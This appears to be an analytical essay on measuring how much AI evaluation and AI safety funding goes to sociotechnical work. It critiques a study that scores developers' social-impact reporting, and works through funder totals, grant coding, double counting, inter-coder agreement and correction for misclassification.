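*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares what developers report about their models' social impact with what others publish. It covers reports that accompanied 186 model releases, including technical papers, blog posts and press releases, and 248 sources published after release. Of those 248 sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained a developer's results for its own and other companies' models. The searches ended in October 2025.

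The researchers scored each source on seven dimensions of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the work. The scale measures how fully a source reports an evaluation, so a badly designed test can score 3 if the source describes it in enough detail.

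Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The selection of sources can explain much of this gap. The gap is too large to result from careless coding, since two annotators independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

### How zeros widen the gap

Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven dimensions, including those it never mentioned, which produced 1,302 scores (186 × 7). Of these, 873, or 67%, were zeros for missing evaluations. The data include third-party sources only where someone had found an evaluation. For example, no third party had evaluated moderation labour, so that category has 186 developer scores, mostly zeros, and no third-party scores.

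Removing the zeros shows how much they matter. Developers have 1,522 scores in total, because the later sources add 220 to the 1,302. Assuming that none of those 220 is a zero, the average for dimensions that developers did report is

(0.77 × 1,522) / (1,522 − 873) = 1.8

The gap shrinks from 1.87 points to about 0.8, so more than half of it comes from developers reporting nothing on a dimension. That is a failing, and the 67% measures it well. But the 0.77 combines how often developers report with how well they do it, while the 2.64 reflects only how well third parties report.

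The remaining gap also needs caution, because third-party papers found in the main search had to be peer reviewed, while developers' blog posts and press releases did not. Reviewers normally insist on a description of methods, which earns a 3.

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to include zeros on both sides. Reuel and colleagues do this in their results for individual developers, where they average all seven dimensions and count a dimension with no third-party evaluation as zero.

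| Developer | Its own release reports | Third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.11 |
| G42 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| Ai2 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | 1.94 |

Third-party evaluations still score higher than developers' own reports for well-known companies, though no third-party average here is close to 2.64. For G42, an Emirati company with one model in the dataset, the developer's own report scores higher because third parties had evaluated only one dimension. Even this comparison favours third parties when a developer has many models, because an evaluation of any one model counts as covering that dimension.

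The paper's regression doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same lopsided data. Reuel and colleagues write that it confirms the gap in all seven dimensions, but it supports a gap in only six. Their estimate for the seventh, moderation labour, is close to zero and extremely uncertain because that dimension has no third-party scores.

Popular models and topics also strongly influence the third-party average. A study that tests 20 models contributes a score for each, so about 230 sources produced 2,719 third-party scores. Just over half of those scores concern sensitive content. A fairer test would check, for each of the 186 releases, whether any outsider had evaluated it on each dimension. The team has published its dataset, so someone could run this test.

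### The decline in reporting

The comparison of developers over time doesn't have this problem, because every release report gets seven scores. Combining the paper's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these annual figures:

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
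| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The large fall in environmental reporting may not reflect a fall in environmental research, because a report could score 1 just by stating which processors the developer used or how long training took. Some developers may have stopped publishing those details to protect commercial secrets.

The trend for bias is weaker. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then jumped to 1.09 in the third, though only 11 models came out that quarter. The mix of developers also changed as more companies entered the market. Reuel and colleagues partly deal with this by following individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

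The team interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to find out why developers report so little. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down bias because of the political climate. Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because it had become a touchy subject. Others blamed a shortage of staff and good methods.

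Ten interviews can't show how common each motive is, and few respondents were from outside Europe and North America. But the interviews suggest that some missing evaluations exist inside companies and others were never done, and a zero in the count could mean either.

### Social impact without society

Most of the seven dimensions don't require sociotechnical work, so these scores don't measure it, even though their subject is social impact. Reuel and colleagues chose the dimensions because developers can usually assess them without knowing how anyone will use the model. A bias benchmark or a test for leaked personal data evaluates the model alone, so counting either as sociotechnical would repeat the mistake of coding by topic.

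The taxonomy behind the study has a second group of evaluations, which cover effects on people and society, such as those on trust, inequality, the concentration of authority and employment. The team left this group out because those effects depend on where and how people use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on every dimension without studying any users.

Moderation labour is the clearest exception, since it concerns the pay and working conditions of people who help to build the system. Only 15 of the 186 release reports, or 8.06%, mentioned it. Their average score was about 1.5, halfway between a vague mention and a concrete result. These 15 scores made up 3.5% of the 429 scores above zero in release reports across all seven dimensions. This is the closest figure to a sociotechnical share in the data, but because the data exclude society-level work, it can't replace the 14.4%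 from 2023 or show a decline since then.

The study also leaves out much of what AI safety researchers would call safety evaluation. The team looked at reports from organisations that test models in cooperation with developers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. Many such tests examine only the model, but some questions in biosecurity need human participants. For example, to learn how much a model helps a novice carry out a dangerous procedure, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools.

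### Newer evaluations with people

Nobody seems to have repeated the count by layer for evaluations published since 2023, but several large studies from 2026 would belong in the upper layers. They include Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Velez and colleagues' field experiment, each with more than 1,000 participants. The field experiment lasted for weeks, which matters because some effects of talking to a chatbot may appear only over time. The 2025 paper by Weidinger and colleagues found that such studies were scarce.

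These studies show that human-interaction evaluation is feasible on a large scale, but they can't be used to update the 14.4% figure. Adding them to the numerator would require adding every new benchmark to the denominator, and researchers can produce benchmarks much faster than field experiments. All three studies also concern individual users. Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Nairobi clinics comes closer to evaluating systemic impact because it tested a tool in ordinary care and measured what happened to patients.

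Some newer methods test people and models together more directly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which gives people increasingly difficult tasks from their own field and compares how they perform when the AI's help is good, mediocre or poor. The researchers found that experts often struggled to notice the AI's mistakes and recover from them. An average score can hide these failures, because frequent small benefits may outweigh a rare disaster. A coder would put the method in the human interaction layer and could also tag it "integrated", since it varies the quality of the AI's help and measures the effect on the person.

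Evaluations built on data from real use are harder to classify. WildBench, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, draws on real conversations between people and chatbots. Its prompts are more realistic than invented ones, but it scores the model's answers and not what users do with them, so a coder should class it as a capability evaluation. A study that used the same conversations to examine how people respond to wrong answers would be an evaluation of human interaction.

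## Breaking down AI safety grants by type of work

Counts of papers and evaluations cover only finished, published work. Grants also pay for training courses, advocacy, salaries and new organisations, so a breakdown of grants can include sociotechnical work that never becomes a paper. But grant records are messier, because funders often don't specify what a grant is for, they publish some grants months late or not at all, and they pass money to one another.

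A count of grants has six steps:

1. List the funders and write down why each one is in or out.
2. Collect one year of grants from the funders' own databases, and save a dated copy because the databases change.
3. Decide whether a multi-year grant counts in full in the year of the award or gets spread over its term.
4. Remove money that appears twice because one funder passed it to another.
5. Code each grant by its stated purpose, or by the recipient's work if the funder states no purpose.
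6. Report the share of dollars and the share of grants.

### The funders and their totals

The most complete current list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund, a platform for posting and funding projects, last updated on 1 November 2026. It gives these figures for 2025:

| Funder | Dollars (million) | Share of dollars | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 72% | 232 |
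| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | Not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 88 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | Not given |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | Not given |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 27 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 144 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 20 |
| **Total** | **566** | **100%** (before rounding) | **511** |

Several of these amounts are estimates, and the list is incomplete. For instance, the Astralis Foundation gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months but publishes no annual figures, so the 2025 total excludes it.

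Manifund supplies 1% of the dollars but 28% of the counted grants. In the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it had more grants than Coefficient (234 versus 226). The November edition counts distinct projects instead, which gives Manifund 144. Grant and project counts can differ a lot because several people often fund the same project. For example, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects under one of its programmes.

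The dollar value of a small grant can understate its importance. *Regranting in 2026* reports that $143,000 given through Manifund in 2023 was the initial funding for Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant.

### One dominant funder

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the listed dollars, so its grants largely determine the result for the whole field. If a coder classes 20% of its money as sociotechnical when the right figure is 10%, the field-wide sociotechnical share is off by about 7 percentage points (0.72 × 10). The same mistake with Manifund's grants changes that share by 0.1 points. A coder with limited time should therefore spend most of it on Coefficient's biggest grants.

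Even Coefficient's total is uncertain. The $409 million combines $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from a general fund for global catastrophic risks, which may include grants unrelated to AI. Leaving out the general fund reduces Coefficient's weight to 67%. The general fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

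Coefficient Giving publishes a total by type of work, but the categories are too broad to show how much of the work is sociotechnical. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and setting up organisations. The post doesn't divide the $351 million between the three kinds of work, and it gives no figure for governance.

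Governance spending can't be calculated by subtracting the $351 million from the Navigating Transformative AI programme's public grants, which total only $324.3 million for 2025. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* describes the programme as covering technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building, so its total should exceed the $351 million by the amount spent on governance. Instead, it is about $27 million lower. Some of the $351 million must therefore be missing from the programme's public list, either because Coefficient filed those grants elsewhere or because it never published them.

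Some grants are also filed under unexpected headings. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records about $1 million from Coefficient in January 2025 for a course that prepares engineers for technical alignment work. Coefficient filed it under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, so a search of the AI heading alone could miss it. Deleting entries with repeated titles can also drop separate grants. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists two grants with the same title and month, November 2024, one for $400,000 and the other for $600,000.

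### Money that passes through several funders

Regranting means passing on money received from another funder. It's common in AI safety, and adding up every funder's total counts regranted money at least twice.

Stephen McAleese avoided counting regranted money twice in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million in 2023 and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. McAleese subtracted payments to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total and kept the fund's own grants. This is usually the better method for measuring types of work, because the final grant has a more specific purpose than the payment to the intermediary.

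Money granted in one year can be regranted in the next. In 2025, Coefficient awarded BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot made almost no grants that year, but by November 2026 it had given out about $9 million. Some of that may have come from Coefficient's 2025 funding, so a count covering both years could include the same money twice, while a count of 2026 alone would not.

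Counting grants twice affects the number of grants more than the dollar total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 17 grants worth $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. If Manifund's total includes these grants, removing the duplicates reduces the $566 million total by only 0.3%, but reduces Manifund's total by 30%.

Starting from the recipients also risks counting money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments in 2025 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind SFF, also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so their money could reach FAR.AI both directly and through that fund. Adding FAR.AI's announcement to the funders' lists would count nearly all of the announced money again.

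Manifund has since built a database called Trace that combines many of these records. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. It can save a coder weeks of collecting records, but the coder still has to classify the grants by type of work. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that they may be wrong. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database also includes rough estimates for funders that don't report their giving. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists an estimated $47 million in total but itemises only 9% of it, so the rest can't be coded.

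### Governance is a different category

Many funders separate "technical" grants from "governance" or "policy" grants. Governance and sociotechnical work overlap, but each includes work that the other doesn't, so a coder who rushes might misclassify grants by treating governance as sociotechnical.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect social outcomes from AI. The funder concentrated on AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a study of nurses using an alert tool would rarely have qualified, even though the definition sounds very close to sociotechnical work.

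Governance programmes also fund engineering. Coefficient's more recent call, summarised in *Request for Proposals*, covers technical AI governance as well as policy, law, international coordination and strategy. The grant-search software company Granted lists control of computing power, model evaluations and standards under technical AI governance. A test of whether a model can write malware may inform a regulator, but running it doesn't require studying the regulator.

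*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money. The grants are intended to strengthen the institutions that govern AI. To try the distinction on them, the last column applies the codebook developed above.

| Recipient | Amount | What the grant pays for | Sociotechnical? |
|---|---|---|---|
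| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate users, for the EU AI Office | No, unless people take part |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organisations | Yes |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the EU AI Office | No, unless people take part |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | Yes |
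| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results | Borderline |

All five grants would count as governance, but only two, with 34% of the $1.16 million, are clearly sociotechnical. Including the dashboard raises the share to 40%. The other 60% is for two sets of manipulation tests, which would also count as sociotechnical if they use human participants, but the funder didn't say whether they do.

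A funder can estimate how much of a mixed grant supports one type of work, rather than assigning the whole grant to a single category. Open Philanthropy sorted its early grants into three bands by how much of each grant supported governance. Of the 37 grants listed, 22 were more than 90% governance, four were between 35% and 90%, and 11 were under 35%. Counting each grant at the bottom of its band gives the equivalent of 21.2 full governance grants, or 57% of the list, and counting each at the top gives 29.45, or 80%. These percentages cover only grants with some governance purpose, and Open Philanthropy called the bands guesses. The method would work equally well for sociotechnical work and takes one quick judgement per grant.

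Classifying grants by title is even faster. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants from Open Philanthropy in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarking. The author first separated out policy grants, usually by grant name alone. A title such as "evaluations" doesn't show whether a project tests a model alone or studies how people use it, so it's unclear how much of the 68% is sociotechnical work.

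### Grants for general support

Grant titles are least useful for general support, which is money given to an organisation without tying it to a project. Coders can exclude these grants, split each one according to the recipient's output, or calculate the lowest and highest shares of sociotechnical work that the grants allow.

Five Coefficient grants from 2025 show how much the choice matters. Two of them build the field by training or attracting people, so the coder applies an extra rule and classifies the work participants are preparing for. The record for FAR.AI comes from Longterm Wiki (2026).

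| Grant | Amount ($ million) | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, to expand technical research | 28.7 | Technical |
| BlueDot Impact, general support | 25.6 | Mixed |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, general support | 3.0 | Sociotechnical, judging by its main work |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, training | 1.0 | Technical |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, fieldbuilding | 0.4 | Sociotechnical |
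| **Total** | **58.7** | |

Excluding general support leaves three grants. One is sociotechnical, but it accounts for only 1.5% of their combined value. This method is simple and treats every recipient alike, but here it leaves out nearly half the money. It also leaves out some of the grants most likely to fund sociotechnical work, since governance research centres depend heavily on general support.

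Splitting grants by output keeps all five. Assuming half of BlueDot's work is sociotechnical, the sociotechnical share is 28%. A careful coder would instead estimate that fraction from BlueDot's courses and its graduates' projects. For a research group, the coder could use the fraction of its papers that are sociotechnical, but this doesn't measure the share of spending, because interviews cost less than computing.

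The sociotechnical share is 6% if none of BlueDot's work is sociotechnical and 49% if all of it is. This range is wide mostly because of a gap in the evidence. Using the midpoint of 28% would mean guessing that half of BlueDot's work is sociotechnical.

The five grants are only those with easily available records, and they make up 14% of Coefficient's listed dollars for the year, so a random sample could look quite different. The grants to FAR.AI and BlueDot also each cover three years. Counting only a third of each changes the range from 6–49% to 15–53%, even with every classification unchanged.

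### Coding the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is easier to examine because it publishes its recommendations in one list. In 2025 it had twelve people evaluate applications on behalf of Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the total recommended at $34.33 million. About 28% of that was in matching pledges, which recipients receive only if they raise money elsewhere, so the amount paid may be less than the total.

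All 88 listed grants are for general support of an organisation or of a named team or project within one, so excluding general support would leave nothing to count. The alternative is to code each recipient by its main work, as in this table of the ten largest.

| Recipient | Amount ($ thousand) | Main work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2,035 | Scenarios and forecasts for advanced AI | Sociotechnical |
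| AI Policy Institute | 1,635 | Polling and policy advocacy | Sociotechnical |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 1,607 | Alignment research, policy and public communication | Mixed |
| SecureDNA | 1,500 | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Outside the pool |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,311 | An online forum and an event venue | Mixed |
| Palisade Research | 1,133 | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | Technical |
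| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 1,022 | Policy and security research | Mixed |
| PIBBSS | 1,014 | Research and fellowships linking AI to biology and social science | Mixed |
| FAR.AI | 919 | Technical research and events | Technical |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 783 | Support for journalists who cover AI | Sociotechnical |

This breakdown excludes SecureDNA because it works on biological security, not AI systems. Of the remaining $11.46 million, 39% to 82% funds sociotechnical work, depending on how the mixed recipients are classified. By number of recipients, the share is 3 to 7 out of 9, or 33% to 78%.

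The lower bound depends heavily on how the AI Futures Project is coded. The project writes about how companies and governments might respond to advanced AI, so it counts as sociotechnical under the codebook. But a coder who regards forecasts of AI capabilities as technical could call it mixed, which would reduce the lower bound from 39% to 21%. The ten largest grants may also be unrepresentative, because the rest of the list includes many smaller grants to individual researchers and small groups working on theory.

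These figures suggest that SFF gives a larger share to sociotechnical work than Coefficient does, but the two samples are too small and too differently chosen to establish that. The figures also depend on a generous definition, since most of the work coded as sociotechnical here is advocacy, forecasting or journalism about AI in general. None of the nine recipients mainly studies how a particular tool fits into a particular workplace, so the share that passes the interaction rule would be close to zero.

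*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used similar bounds to estimate how much funding went to AI as a whole. It assigned 89 recipients to one or two causes each and estimated that AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, or 82% to 89% of the total. The range is narrow because most organisations work either only on AI or not on it at all. Organisations that combine technical and social work within AI are far more common than those that combine AI with other causes.

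### Why programme labels mislead

Funders' own labels usually describe a cause, a value or an internal budget rather than a type of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, has a "fairness" track and a "freedom" track alongside its main one. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances. Both engineers and sociologists can give that as a reason to fund their work.

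The total for fairness funding depends on whether grants are counted by evaluation track or by the applicants' own labels. Evaluators on the fairness track, who included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, recommended $1.8 million in 2025, or 5% of the round. Applications that applicants had marked as relevant to fairness received $14.31 million, or 42%, because evaluators on every track could fund them. The fairness evaluators gave $170,000 to a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University and the same amount to FAR.AI, whose work is mostly technical.

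The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists from different countries together to work on reducing risks from AI. Packard filed the 2025 grant of $300,000 under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant of $150,000 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Packard's support fell by half, but a count of only its democracy grants would make the 2026 grant look like the start of its funding for this work.

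Coefficient has a similar example. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a call for projects on understanding, governing and preparing for the societal effects of transformative AI. The call appears under global health and wellbeing, so a list built from AI safety programmes would probably omit it, even though it is closer to the critics' concerns than most grants on the list.

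"Technical" is a more reliable label. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) lists 21 research areas for a single funding call, starting with ways to make models ignore their safety training. But technical programmes can still include sociotechnical projects, and the UK government has funded at least one plausible example.

### A wider pool

Nearly all the money in the bulletin comes from donors concerned with catastrophic risk. McAleese's survey was likewise explicitly limited to risks from advanced AI, leaving out effects on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. A sociotechnical share calculated from lists like these largely misses foundations that fund work on AI and society under other names, so it makes sense to calculate a second share from a wider pool.

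Britain's AI Security Institute runs two relevant programmes. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first awards from one of them, the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund. The fund may also pay for later rounds, so dividing £27 million by 60 could overstate the average grant. Backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which are already in the bulletin, and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million.

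The institute describes three of the 60 projects. Two are technical. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system that tracks the reliability of its information, and physicists at Stanford are making the results of AI training more predictable. In the third, economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are designing incentives and institutions around deployed AI systems and modelling how a system adapts to its users. This project probably counts as sociotechnical under the codebook, although a stricter coder could object that the work is mathematical theory.

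The institute's Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects meant to help society withstand AI-related risks in areas such as health care, finance and energy. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives no total for them. The institute's separate Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, and 20 grants of that size would total £4 million.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI models, describes its *AI Safety Fund* as a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Tallinn. The fund supports research on making advanced models safer and on independent testing of their capabilities, and has already distributed most of its money.

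Humanity AI is much bigger. According to Granted's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, announced it in October 2025 as a five-year, $500 million fund. It is meant to support "people-centered" AI, with grants starting in 2026 for democracy, education and the protection of creative work.

The next table combines the 2025 totals with a typical year of these wider programmes. It rests on the following assumptions:

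- Coefficient's five grants and SFF's nine represent all their AI grants.
- Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund support only technical work.
- The other funders in the bulletin could be anywhere from 0% to 100% sociotechnical.
- Humanity AI spends $100 million a year, all of it on sociotechnical work.
- The Alignment Project spends its whole budget in one year, and at most a third of it is sociotechnical.
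- The systemic grants total £4 million, and at least half of that is sociotechnical.
- The AI Safety Fund spends $5 million a year, and a pound is worth $1.33.
- Overlaps between funders are small enough to ignore.

| Source of money | Total ($ million) | Lowest sociotechnical amount | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 24 | 202 |
| Longview, Macroscopic, Tactical Opportunities, Manifund and Long-Term Future Fund | 112 | 0 | 112 |
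| SFF, AI grants only | 29 | 11 | 24 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Funders in the bulletin** | **560** | **35 (6%)** | **338 (60%)** |
| Humanity AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alignment Project | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Safety Fund | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wider pool** | **706** | **138 (20%)** | **455 (64%)** |

Widening the pool triples the lower figure and hardly changes the upper one. Humanity AI accounts for almost all of the increase. Adding only the British programmes and the AI Safety Fund gives a range of 6% to 59%. The lower figure therefore depends mainly on whether Humanity AI, a fund for democracy, education and creative work, is counted as AI safety. A critic who considers safety and ethics a single field would include it, while someone testing whether self-described safety funders neglect institutions would leave it out.

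The upper figures are high mainly because little is known about the recipients of general support and the funders without itemised lists. Coding every Coefficient grant would narrow the range far more than adding another small programme, though adding another large one could still overturn the result. Granted also reports that Current AI, a coalition, has started with $400 million, almost as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. The table omits it because Granted gives too little detail about its purposes to code them.

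### Giving in 2026

The 2025 shares are already a poor guide to current funding. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 5% |
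| SFF | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 53 | 3% |
| **Total** | **1,852** | **100%** (before rounding) |

Coefficient's share falls, so an error of 10 percentage points in coding its grants now changes the total by about 5 points. But the funders are less independent than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants and is among the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which a panel of evaluators distributes several donors' money.

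The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological security, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. The work on young people is likely to be sociotechnical, but nobody outside the foundation can tell how much money that work will get, so the foundation could add 0 to 13 percentage points to the sociotechnical share for 2026.

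Single grants can now visibly change the breakdown too. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is almost 9% of all expected giving in 2026. Coefficient also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. All three grants fund technical work. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI is harder to classify, because Epoch tests models and collects data on the industry but is also starting programmes on the economics of AI.

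None of the three technical grants appears in Coefficient's public database. The two funds that the bulletin tracks list 88 grants for 2026, worth $287 million. If a coder found that 20% of that money was sociotechnical, adding the missing $240 million would lower the share to 11%. The gap in the records would make the field look more sociotechnical than it is, and the coder could correct for it only because Coefficient mentioned the grants in a blog post.

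BlueDot now makes more grants than any other funder. By 1 November 2026 it had made about 1,250 grants that year, mostly small ones to individuals and new projects, totaling about $9 million. That is 14 times as many grants as Coefficient's two funds list for the year, but 3% as much money. A breakdown of 2026 grants by number would therefore mostly reflect what BlueDot's applicants want to do, although Coefficient's priorities would still largely determine a breakdown by dollars.

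## Correcting a count and allowing for what it leaves out

A finished count will include some wrong labels and miss some work that never reached the pool. Coders can measure the labeling errors by checking a sample of their labels, and can often correct for them. They usually can't measure the missing work, but they can work out how far it could change the share.

### Agreement between coders

The usual first check is to have two people code the same papers independently. Suppose they both read 100 papers and each marks 8 as sociotechnical, but only 4 papers are on both lists.

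| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| **Total** | **8** | **92** | **100** |

They agree on 92 papers, which sounds excellent. But two coders who each marked 8 papers at random would also agree most of the time. On average, both would say yes to 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of papers and no to 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64%, so they would agree on 85.28% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 14.72% the real coders achieved:

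kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate.

Kappa can look very low when one label is much more common than the other, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.72% for these coders, and their score rises to 0.91. The kappa of 0.46 that Silva and Oduro report for their second pass looks better given that AC1 for the same decisions was 0.79. About 77% of papers passed, which lowers kappa, and human review supported the study's model in 29 of the 34 disagreements.

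The two hypothetical coders deserve less trust. Measuring the share of a rare type of paper depends on finding those papers, and each coder picks only half of the papers the other picks. Either coder alone would report 8%. The share is 4% if both must say yes and 12% if one yes is enough. If researchers publish all four cells of the table, readers can calculate any of these shares.

Coders can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they are language models. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, had 15 models decide which papers belonged in published literature reviews. The models mostly agreed with one another (average AC1 0.83), but the eight newer ones averaged only 0.365 against the human reviewers' decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two models is therefore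 a poor substitute for checking their labels against careful human judgements.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose 100 of 2,000 papers are sociotechnical, a true share of 5%. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 correctly flags 80 of the 100. If its specificity is 0.95, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 papers. It flags 175 papers in total, so the raw share is 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged papers are false positives.

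Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the raw share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation of the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Every flagged paper is either a sociotechnical paper that the model caught or another paper that it flagged by mistake:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

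Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

and rearranging gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 2,000 papers, that is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%.

With the same two error rates, the raw share can be too high or too low:

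| True share | Observed share | False positives among flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

At a true share of 20%, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. Errors also make differences between fields look smaller. A field with a true share of 5% has five times the share of a field with 1%, but its raw share is only about one and a half times as high.

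The correction may hardly matter for a common category. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and correcting for these raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%.

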